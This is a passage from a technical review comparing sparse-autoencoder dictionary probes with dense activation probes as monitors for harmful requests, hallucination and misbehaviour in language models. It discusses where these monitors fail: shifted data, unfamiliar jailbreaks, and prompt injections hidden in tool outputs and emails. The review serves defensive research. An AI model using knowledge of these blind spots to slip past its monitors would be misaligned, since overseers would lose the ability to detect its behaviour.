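Suppose a dictionary has W features, one of which is active on every positive example, and each unrelated feature is active on half of all texts. After n positives, about W/2ⁿ unrelated features will have been active on all of them by chance. With W = 16,384, about 2,048 unrelated features remain after three positives, 16 after ten and one after fourteen. Doubling W requires only one more positive to leave the same number of unrelated features, so the number of positives needed grows with the logarithm of W.

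If the behaviour depends on a combination of k of the dictionary's W features, the examples have to distinguish between roughly Wᵏ combinations, which takes on the order of k log W examples. For k = 5 and W = 16,384, that is about 50 using natural logarithms, up to a constant factor. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, and if the number of examples it needs is proportional to the number of weights, using the dictionary takes far fewer labels.

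*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that if a few inputs are enough for a task, logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Dense probes normally use an L2 penalty, which penalises the squares of the weights. Ng proved that with this penalty, the number of examples needed on some tasks grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. In his simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, L1 regression still made few errors with 1,000 inputs, while L2 regression was close to guessing.

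The difference comes from a property called rotational invariance. If someone rotates the data, so that each new input is a mixture of the old ones, L2 regression makes the same predictions. It therefore has no advantage when the answer depends on a single input. An L1 penalty favours solutions that use few inputs. This helps little on raw activations if the model spreads each concept over many neurons, but an SAE re-expresses the activations as inputs that are supposed to correspond to concepts.

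### Why 50 against 3,584 is the wrong comparison

Ng's worst-case result for L2 regression shows that some tasks are hard, but detecting spam or deception need not be one of them. Ng also points out that classifiers of this type can work well even with infinitely many inputs, provided a wide enough margin separates the classes. Adding irrelevant inputs does harm because it pushes the examples further apart without widening the margin, and performance depends on the size of the margin relative to the spread of the data.

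Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, give bounds that make this precise. Let R be the greatest length of any activation, and let γ be the distance by which the training examples clear the boundary between the classes. For a linear probe whose weight vector has length 1, the main term in the bound on its error is proportional to

R / (γ√n)

where n is the number of examples. The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to (R/γ)², and the dimension of the activations doesn't appear. If R is 10 and γ is 2, the ratio squared is 25, whether the activations have 3,584 entries or a million. If γ is only 0.2, it is 2,500. The corresponding bound for L1 does depend on the number of inputs, through a factor of √(log W), and it uses the largest single feature strength in place of R.

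These are upper bounds with loose constants, so they can't predict how many labels either method will need. But they show that comparing 50 with 3,584 sets a favourable case for dictionaries against an unfavourable one for dense probes. In practice, dense probes can work with very little data. Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector, described in the previous section, got its direction from one question and two answers.

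The argument also assumes that a few features capture the behaviour. If the behaviour is spread over 200 features instead of five, k log W rises from about 50 to about 1,900. If the dictionary lacks the concept, extra labels can only help the probe find features that correlate with it.

To recover what the dictionary had missed, Bricken and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the residual (the difference between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction) and gave its output to the dictionary probe as one more input. This closed the gap where features had done worse than raw activations, but it requires fitting a dense classifier, which gives up the supposed saving in labels. The residual by itself also did about as well as the features or the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE's sparsity penalty makes feature strengths too small, which leaves a remnant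 of every feature in the residual.

A detector with few inputs does not necessarily need a dictionary either. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) fitted L1 logistic regressions directly to the neurons of six open models. One or two neurons were enough to predict that a model would fail to call a tool it needed, and two to sixteen were enough to predict that it would call one unnecessarily. AUCs for both were about 0.90 to 1.00. Detecting invalid arguments in a tool call took about 128 neurons and gave AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. These detectors matched or beat dense ones.

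Ke and colleagues chose their pool of candidate neurons by how much each contributed to the model's computation. A random pool of the same size did almost as well, with an AUC at most 0.011 lower. The information was apparently available from many neurons, so a detector that works with a short list of inputs is weak evidence that those inputs represent the behaviour. Ke and colleagues did not test what happens with only a handful of positive examples.

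### Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers

Tillman and Mossing modelled their recipe on the one Bricken and colleagues had used at Anthropic. Bricken's team trained classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and on prompts written by people. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had a million features. They trained the classifiers on features with an L1 penalty and those on raw activations with an L2 penalty.

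Max-pooling let features outperform raw activations on every synthetic set of prompts. On the human-written prompts, raw activations were slightly ahead, and reading the last token worked better than pooling. Bricken and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but they note that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which may let it fit quirks of the synthetic data. One feature with a large weight, for example, responded to instructions about academic formatting. The human-written prompts, where the dictionary brought no advantage, are the more relevant test because a monitor has to work on prompts that people write.

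Their most favourable result came from prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. On these prompts, the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier, using a dictionary trained mostly on biology text. Rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message spelling also changed how the raw-activation classifier labelled it, but not how the feature classifier did. Features may therefore represent a topic more consistently than raw activations do when the language, encoding or spelling changes. However, in Tillman and Mossing's tests, dictionary probes transferred poorly from English to other languages.

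Features were also easier to inspect. Bricken and colleagues built decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no checks. One small tree used just three features, including one for mentions of dangerous pathogens. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, though trees built on features were more accurate than trees built on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues concluded that features add considerable complexity and that raw activations may be preferable when performance matters most. They described their results as preliminary, and they didn't vary the number of labels, so their experiments provide no direct evidence that dictionaries reduce the number of labels needed.

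### Choosing a feature by its description

With no positive examples, an operator can search the automatic feature descriptions for the behaviour, pick a feature and raise an alarm when it activates strongly. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, can be used to compare this method with others. It tests whether a detector can separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, for 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 labelled texts for training and 72 for testing, and half of each set is positive.

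*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) reports the benchmark's earlier scores alongside those of a new method. All the scores are for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and the dictionary has about 16,000 features.

| Detector | Use of the labelled texts | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matched by its description | None | 0.755 |
| Language model prompted with the concept | None | 0.921 |
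| Best single feature in the dictionary | To choose the feature | 0.911 |
| Best single cluster (Rumbelow) | To choose the cluster | 0.937 |
| Classifier on word counts | To fit the classifier | 0.931 |
| Dense linear probe | To fit the probe | 0.946 |
| Difference between class means | To compute the direction | 0.946 |

The test favors features chosen by description, because AxBench took its concepts from this dictionary's automatic descriptions, so a feature with the right description always existed. An operator looking for sabotage, for example, has no such guarantee. Even so, these features came last in the table, far behind asking a language model, which also needs no labels. If the scores of positives and negatives followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.755 would mean catching about 9% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 37% for an AUC of 0.921. Feature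 strengths don't follow bell curves, since most are zero, but the gap in practice could well be about that large.

Using the labels instead of the description to choose a feature raised the score from 0.755 to 0.911, closing most of the gap to the dense probe. So the dictionary often contained a good detector, and the description led to the wrong feature. But anyone with 144 labelled texts could have trained the dense probe and scored higher. Even counting words scored higher than the best single feature, which suggests that many AxBench concepts are closely tied to vocabulary. Misbehaviour that doesn't involve particular words may be harder for every method in the table to detect.

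Rumbelow's own method replaces the SAE with clustering. It processes activations in batches, adding each one to the nearest existing cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starting a new cluster. The detector for a concept is the cluster whose average direction best separates the labelled training texts. The clustering used about a thousandth of the tokens needed to train a comparable SAE. The method's score of 0.937 is the best of ten configurations, the lowest of which scored 0.832, and five of the ten beat the best single SAE feature. Much of a dictionary's benefit may therefore come from having thousands of ready-made directions to choose from, however they are produced. Rumbelow calls the method unsupervised, but choosing the cluster requires labels, so the score doesn't show what an operator without labels could achieve.

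An experiment in Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also casts doubt on automatic descriptions, although it concerned steering, in which researchers force a feature to a high value and check whether its topic appears in the model's output. They matched features to the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had put on their posts. For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. Steering with the 50 best matches from a site worked much better than steering with random features and their published descriptions, and for several sites it worked as well as a standard fine-tuning method.

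Better descriptions were only part of the reason. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even under their original descriptions, so the selection had also found unusually good features. Their method required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts, so it could help someone build a catalogue of features for common topics, but not find features for a failure that has happened only three times.

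An accurate description of a feature can also mislead. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) compares two ways of scoring feature descriptions written by language models. One tests how well a description predicts which texts will activate the feature. The other tests whether texts written to fit the description activate it. The paper shows that the first gives higher scores to broad categories, such as "code syntax and structure", and the second to specific concepts within them, such as variable assignment in one programming language. The published examples are the ten features on which the two scores disagreed most, so the typical discrepancy is smaller. But an operator who picks a feature because its description names a broad behaviour may get a detector for only one narrow form of it.

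An operator can watch several features at once, but this makes thresholds harder to set. If ten features each have their own threshold, keeping the total false-alarm rate below 1% may mean allowing each feature only 0.1%. By the method described in the first section, that takes 2,995 harmless cases instead of 299. The operator can avoid this by combining the features into one score, for example by dividing each feature by its typical maximum on harmless text and taking the largest result. A single threshold on that score needs only 299 harmless cases, as long as they are separate from those used to find the typical maximums.

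## Tests with few, unbalanced or wrong labels

If the argument in the previous section is right, dictionary probes should beat dense ones when labels are scarce. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had tested only one task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 and expected to find this advantage, but on average they did not find it.

### Measuring what a dictionary adds

Each of the 113 datasets pairs a yes-or-no question with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some questions are easy for a language model, such as whether a message is spam, and others are hard, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. The researchers ran every text through Gemma-2-9B, recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token, and trained both kinds of probe on these activations.

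They trained the dense probes with five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the directions along which the activations vary most, nearest neighbours (which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network. They tried ten settings of each. They trained the dictionary probes only with logistic regression, on 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

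A practitioner doesn't have to commit to one kind of probe in advance, since it is possible to train several and keep the best. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured how much dictionary probes add to the dense methods:

1. Train all the dense methods and pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
2. Record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the dictionary probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new choice.
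4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Adding dictionary probes to the candidates can lower the test score of the probe that gets chosen. Suppose the best dense probe has an AUC of 0.93 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while a dictionary probe has 0.95 and 0.89. A practitioner who picks by validation score chooses the dictionary probe, and the test AUC is 0.02 lower. A researcher who picks by test score will never see such a loss, because adding a candidate cannot lower the best test score. The team had made this mistake itself. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers recall that some early wins for dictionaries on noisy datasets vanished once they chose between methods by validation score. Promising results also kept disappearing when they worked harder on the baselines.

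### Few, unbalanced and flipped labels

With 1,024 training examples, or all available examples for smaller datasets, this procedure picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit here because a dense probe already works well with plenty of balanced data.

The researchers tested scarcity with 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. The dictionary probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any size. Validation gives almost no guidance at the smallest sizes. With three examples or fewer, the researchers had to choose between probes by AUC on the training data, and with 4 to 12 they held out two examples at a time. Most methods had a perfect score at these sizes, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the dictionary. The comparison there therefore comes close to replacing the dense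 probe with a dictionary probe. An operator with three positive examples would have the same difficulty telling which probe is better.

The class imbalance tests varied the share of positives in the training set from 5% to 95% and used the same share in the test set. The procedure tended to pick dictionary probes when positives were very rare or very common, but again the average did not improve.

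In the test of wrong labels, up to half of the training labels were flipped at random and the test labels were left correct. Choosing a probe by validation score makes little sense when the validation labels are wrong too, so the test directly compared logistic regression on raw activations with a dictionary probe on 128 features. The probe on raw activations did better on average, though the dictionary probe did better on many datasets. The dictionary probe did poorly as the noise increased.

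Random errors in labels act much like a shortage of labels. Suppose the two classes are equally large and a fraction q of the labels is flipped. The texts labelled positive are then a mixture of true positives and true negatives, in proportions 1 − q and q, and the reverse holds for the texts labelled negative. The difference between the two class means becomes

(1 − 2q)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the true means. The difference keeps its direction but shrinks, while the random variation around it stays about as large. Estimating the direction equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many examples. With 30% of labels flipped, that factor is 6.25, so 1,024 examples are worth about 164 correctly labelled ones. With half the labels flipped, nothing remains to learn. A dictionary probe may suffer twice, because it relies on these shrunken differences first to select its features and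 then to weight them. Real annotators' mistakes are rarely random, however. If they consistently mislabel one kind of borderline text, the direction itself changes and more data of the same kind doesn't correct it.

The predicted saving in labels may not have appeared because the argument for it assumes that a few features capture the behaviour, whereas most of the concepts tested seem to be spread over many dictionary entries. When Kantamneni and colleagues increased the number of features in the probe from 1 to 512, AUC kept rising on almost every dataset, usually smoothly. If two or three features had captured a task, AUC would have jumped when those features entered the probe and then levelled off.

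The results also held for Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary from a different family, when labels were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or noisy. The researchers also compared eight dictionary designs published in 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The choice of layer may have favoured the dense probes. Kantamneni and colleagues picked layer 20 because the dense methods did best there. In the comments on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a reader objected that a concept might need only a few features at one layer and many at another. A dense probe can cope with a poor layer by combining many weakly related directions, which a probe limited to a few features can't do. Someone replied that a fixed layer does favour dense probes somewhat, but expected the effect to be small. But Kantamneni and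 colleagues also used test scores to choose the dictionaries and the number of features, a slight leak of test data that should have helped the dictionary probes.

### When the test data change

Kantamneni and colleagues built or borrowed shifted test sets for eight of the tasks. Two, on judging grammar and matching questions with answers, came from a collection of harder examples. For three tasks about finding a phrase in a text, they translated the text into another language. For the last three, which concern historical figures, they changed how the names were written or substituted cartoon characters. They trained logistic regression and a single dictionary probe on ordinary data, then tested both on 300 shifted examples. Logistic regression generally held up better.

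A feature automatically described as responding to mentions of living rooms and parlours detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. When GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It detected an English expression rather than the idea of a living room, and an operator who tested it only on English would not have discovered this.

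The researchers also checked whether the dictionary probes relied on spurious features. For three of the tasks, they had a language model describe the eight features that differed most between the classes. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and was told to put spurious ones last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for matching questions with answers. These gains are small compared with the AUC lost to the shift, so spurious features were not the main cause of the loss. The ranking was also imperfect. For "living room", o1 put a feature described as laboratory equipment last, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65.

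### Pooling and the stronger baseline

All the results so far come from probes that read only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for dictionaries with max-pooling, which takes each feature's maximum over the whole text, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on a random selection of their datasets. Dictionary probes outperformed the dense methods on 2.2% of these datasets when reading only the last token, and on 19.6% with max-pooling.

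The dense probes, however, were still reading one token. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, which works poorly. An attention probe is a better way to let a dense probe read the whole text. For a text with activations x₁ to x_T, it computes

score = Σ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The vector v serves as an ordinary probe's weights, and q determines how much each token counts. When each method could use either its last-token or its pooled probe, the dictionary's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

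These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins among the 46 datasets for which the paper lists scores, so the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% comes down to five datasets. The AUCs on single tasks show the effect more clearly:

| Task | Dense, last token | Dictionary, last token | Dictionary, maximum | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this New York place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
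| Is this text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is this answer about everyday physics right? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

On the first two tasks, the pooled dictionary probe beats the last-token dense probe because it uses more of the text. A researcher who compared only these two probes would have wrongly credited the dictionary. On the tweets, the dictionary probe keeps a tiny lead. On the physics questions, max-pooling lowers performance, perhaps because the model evaluates the answer only after processing the whole text.

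The attention probe has twice as many weights as a linear one, 7,168 instead of 3,584 on Gemma-2-9B. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't repeat the pooling comparison across training-set sizes, so max-pooled features might still have an advantage over attention probes when there are few training examples.

### OpenAI's tests on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion about dictionaries in April 2025. They tested the GPT-4o dictionary described in the previous section on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence and hallucination, and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. For harassment and violence, they used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. For hallucination, the model answered each of a set of difficult factual questions five times, and they kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. The probe had to tell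 the right answers from the wrong ones, and no question appeared in both the training and the test data. They varied the number of training examples and kept the two classes equal in size throughout.

They compared a dense probe on the last token and a dictionary probe on max-pooled features against prompted probing and the model's own answer, the two methods described earlier that rely on a monitoring question.

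Prompted probing performed best when there were few labels, and about as well as the dictionary probe when there were many. The dictionary probe beat the plain dense probe on most tasks, as Tillman and Mossing also emphasised in a summary on LessWrong. The exception was film reviews.

The model's own answer was a strong baseline for harassment and violence, but every trained probe was much better than it at detecting hallucinations. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer will often confirm it when asked, which may explain the difference. Tillman and Mossing think their figures for the model's own answers are probably too low, because they put little work into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. Current models, which are far stronger than GPT-4o, would probably narrow the gap further.

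They also tested a method that finds a direction without labels. It takes the activations after the monitoring question, computes the differences between all pairs of texts, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. If the question has made violence prominent in the activations, that direction should separate violent texts from harmless ones. Labels are then needed only to decide which end of the direction is the violent one. With few labels, this did about as well as prompted probing on some tasks, but it did not beat the model's own answer. Since the method requires giving the model the question anyway, an operator without labels might as well use the answer.

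To test distribution shift, Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single prompts and longer conversations. They ran both tests for harassment and violence, making four cases. They compared probes that did equally well on familiar data, so that a probe could not look robust just by being better overall. Dictionary probes transferred worse than plain dense probes in two of the four cases, while prompted probes transferred at least as well as plain ones in all four. The failures between languages recall the "living room" feature, although Tillman and Mossing used a different model with a much larger dictionary.

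Tillman and Mossing didn't compare any of these methods with a model fine-tuned as a monitor. They mention that, in an informal comparison, a much smaller moderation model trained on a larger dataset matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence. An operator with that much labelled data may not need to read activations.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from pooling. Tillman and Mossing's dense probes read one token, while their dictionary probes read the whole passage, which often runs to hundreds of tokens and may have a threat anywhere in it. Tillman and Mossing tried averaging and max-pooling the raw activations, which made the dense probes worse, but they did not try an attention probe. Their comparison therefore resembles the one in which Kantamneni and colleagues saw the dictionary's wins rise from 1 dataset to 9. Adding an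 attention probe reduced those wins to 4.

Two of Tillman and Mossing's own results support this explanation. First, prompted probing matched the dictionary without using one. They suggest that max-pooling features gathers information from the whole text, much as the question in prompted probing does. Second, pooling the encoder's values before the step that sets most of them to zero worked equally well, so the sparsity of the features on each token did not matter here. The useful part of the dictionary seems to have been its large set of directions that make sense to pool over.

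Other differences favoured the dictionary at OpenAI. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on the model they were monitoring, while Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries released by others for general use. Kantamneni and colleagues also chose among five methods for their dense probes, while Tillman and Mossing used only logistic regression. And a win on most of four tasks is much weaker evidence than an average over 113, since the four may happen to suit pooled features.

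Pooling may not explain every positive result. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* considers another favourable study, by Gallifant and colleagues, which compared dictionary probes on Gemma models with dense probes that read the last token. Pooling alone can't explain why this study disagrees with the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, because both examined pooled features. The survey recommends fixing the model, layer, data and tuning effort, then varying pooling and feature selection separately. Kantamneni and colleagues directly tested one difference between the studies. Gallifant and colleagues had improved their probes by replacing each feature's strength with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, but the same change made Kantamneni and colleagues' dictionary probes worse.

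### Newer dictionaries and known features

*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tests a new dictionary design on the same 113 datasets as the 2025 tests. In an ordinary SAE, a feature can become active partly because its encoder weights or its constant are large. The new design applies a learned transformation to the activation as a whole, then chooses features only by how well their directions match the result. It did better than the available dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on a separate benchmark of 36 tasks. On the 113 datasets, its advantage over them was marginal, and one older design beat it in some settings.

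The experiments by Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues don't support their broad claim that improved dictionaries, including their own, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. They tested only the standard setting with plentiful labels, so they did not retest scarce, unbalanced or noisy labels. They also limited the number of inputs when comparing dictionaries with dense activations, allowing only 1 to 32 on the 36-task benchmark. This limit matters if a person has to read the detector's inputs, but a deployed dense probe can use all of them.

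The dictionaries may perform poorly because people ask about concepts that the language model doesn't represent as features, or because the SAE doesn't recover the features that exist. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) helps separate these explanations because it used synthetic activations generated from known features, so every target was a real feature. The best dictionary reached an F1 score of only about 0.88, while dense probes reached 0.974. (F1 combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Imperfect training of the dictionary is therefore enough to cause a gap, even when the feature exists. But the dense probes learned from 2 million labelled activations, so this experiment doesn't show which method needs fewer labels.

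Other work from 2026 questions how much training a dictionary contributes. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labelled texts to choose the best single dictionary feature for each class, and the best single coordinate from a standard decomposition that involves no sparse training. On 1,200 further texts, the coordinates detected the classes better than the dictionary features did. The comparison is imperfect because the two pools of candidates differed in size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random features did as well as trained ones in probes with few inputs.

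*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models. A toxicity detector built from their features kept about 99% of its performance when the researchers chose the features with only a tenth of the labelled data. This is the most encouraging recent result for someone with few labels, and it suggests that labelling more data beyond a certain point helps little. But the result only compares the detector with itself, so it doesn't show that a dense probe would have needed more labels.

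### Three positives among thousands of negatives

Neither of the two main studies tested the company's situation, with three examples of a new kind of spam and thousands of ordinary emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that earlier tests of imbalance stopped at 5% positives. At 5%, a set of 1,024 examples still has 51 positives, whereas three positives among 1,750 ordinary emails is less than 0.2%. Tyagi and Heimersheim's own averages don't separate dictionary probes from dense ones.

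This gap matters because the theoretical case for dictionaries is strongest there. The previous section's example had 16,384 features, with each unrelated one active on half of all texts. Requiring a feature to be active on three positives left about 2,048 unrelated features. Also requiring it to be inactive on three negatives still leaves about 256.

With 1,750 ordinary emails, the operator can discard every feature that is active on more than 1% of them. Each unrelated feature that remains has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being active on all three positives, so the expected number that pass by luck is below 0.02. Most of the narrowing comes from the ordinary emails, which take no effort to label. A balanced test with three examples of each class can't show this benefit.

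Dense probes also gain from extra negatives, as the spam and honesty experiments showed, so the calculation doesn't establish which method would perform better. It covers only features that match the labels by chance. If all three spam messages mention the same bank, a feature for that bank will pass the filter as easily as a feature for the fraud, and more ordinary emails won't remove it unless some of them mention the bank too.

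Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing both compared methods by AUC, so their results don't show which method has higher recall at a low false-positive rate. A feature that is zero on nearly all harmless text could catch more positives at a 1% false-positive rate than a dense probe with a higher AUC, or it could catch fewer if it responds to only one form of the behaviour. A useful test would train both kinds of probe on the same few positives and thousands of negatives, apply them to every token, and compare their recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

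## Tests on attacks and data unlike the training set

A deployed monitor receives text unlike its training data, because attackers reword their requests and customers write in ways that synthetic examples don't reproduce. Kantamneni and colleagues saw no advantage from dictionaries on eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, but most of those tasks, such as judging grammar, have little to do with catching misbehaviour. An advantage was plausible because a probe limited to a few features, each representing a concept such as violence, has much less room to fit accidental patterns in its training data than a dense probe with thousands of weights.

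### New forms and new kinds of harm

Researchers usually train a probe on some forms of a harm and test it on others. The training data might contain plain requests for help with a fraud, and the test data the same requests inside a piece of fiction. The label still applies because both are harmful requests. It would not cover a new kind of harm. For example, even a perfect detector of harmful requests would not have flagged the repeated mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models.

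In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, trained dense probes on Llama-3.1-8B using 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out either one dataset at a time or a whole category of attack. Two of the datasets consist of direct requests for harmful help. When he left out only one of these, the probes caught 71.1% of its prompts on average, but when he left out both, they caught only 44.6%. Leaving out the whole category made little difference for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, or for malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents.

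Even the harder test is easier than detecting an unanticipated failure. The training data always included other malicious prompts, and Fomin could score the probes only because someone had already named and labelled the category left out of training.

### Harmful requests behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether dictionary probes work better on new attacks. The probe had to classify whether a user's request was harmful. A harmful request kept that label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

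The training set had 4,046 prompts, combining harmful ones from one public dataset with ordinary ones from another. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks. They also wrapped harmful-looking text in innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting dangerous vocabulary. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were absent from the training data.

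A dense probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. The best single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, a dictionary probe fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse on the shifted set. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Choosing the features with an L1 penalty instead of by the difference in their average strength gave similar results.

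Smith and colleagues suspected that the dictionary's training data contained too little conversation. The data was ordinary writing formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model. Fine-tuning the dictionary on real chat exchanges closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training a new dictionary on chat from the start worked no better. Pooling did not explain the gap either, since max-pooling was only slightly better than using only the token that marks the end of the user's turn, probably because the model gathers the relevant information there.

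The researchers also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe can use every feature at once, so any drop in performance must come from information that the SAE discarded. The table shows how much worse it performed than a probe trained on the original activations.

| Dictionary | Loss on familiar test prompts | Loss on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
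| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The discarded information hardly matters for familiar prompts, so an operator who tests only on those will not notice the loss. On new attacks, it could be serious. If these differences are in AUC, the original dictionary lowers AUC on the shifted data from 0.999 to about 0.951. If the scores also follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 98% to about 50%.

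Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. The label may also depend on the annotators' values, though it would then be surprising that a dense probe generalises so well. Or the concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the concept's components badly or missed some of them. A dictionary may also represent spurious patterns just as cleanly as relevant ones, in which case sparsity would not steer a probe toward the relevant ones.

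The reconstruction test is evidence that some components are missing. But fine-tuning closed half the gap for feature-based probes while removing only about a fifth of the reconstruction loss, so cleaner features, not only better coverage, probably account for much of the probes' improvement.

After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The comparison was slightly unfair to dictionaries because the team had used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences that might otherwise have misled the dense probe.

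### Dense probes that fail

An AUC of 0.999 on new attacks is unusual. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) trained dense probes on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets, depending on the model and the training data.

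The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had mostly learned how the harmful datasets were phrased. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

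Wang and colleagues' result differs from DeepMind's partly because DeepMind's training data included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests with harmful-looking text, so neither phrasing nor vocabulary separated the classes. Another reason is that Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which a uniform drop in scores can sharply reduce without changing the AUC.

Fomin's tests show both problems and compare dense probes with dictionary probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where each dataset appears in both training and test data. It fell to 0.912 when he left each dataset out of training in turn. The dictionary probe's AUC on left-out datasets was 0.838. The next table gives the share of prompts from left-out datasets that each probe classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5, with larger datasets counting for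 more.

| Monitored model | Dense probe | Dictionary probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Fomin concludes that the dense probe's advantage is specific to Llama. But on Gemma the dense probe had an AUC of 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama-3.1-8B. It apparently ranked the prompts well but did badly because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for the new data. If an operator used ordinary traffic to reset the threshold, the dictionary's advantage on Gemma might therefore be much smaller.

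Results also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On Llama-3.3-70B, the dictionary probe caught every malicious instruction hidden in the output of an agent's tools, while a dense probe on the same layer caught 28.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes did about equally well on these attacks. But on a dataset made up almost entirely of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the dense probe classified 63.1% correctly and the dictionary probe 26.1%.

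Fomin's work supports the suggestion that dictionaries represent spurious patterns cleanly. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier could name the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using features, against 86.4% using raw activations from the same layer. To find the features responsible for poor transfer, he compared each feature's weight w in the full probe with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after leaving out dataset i:

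retention = minimum over i of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w

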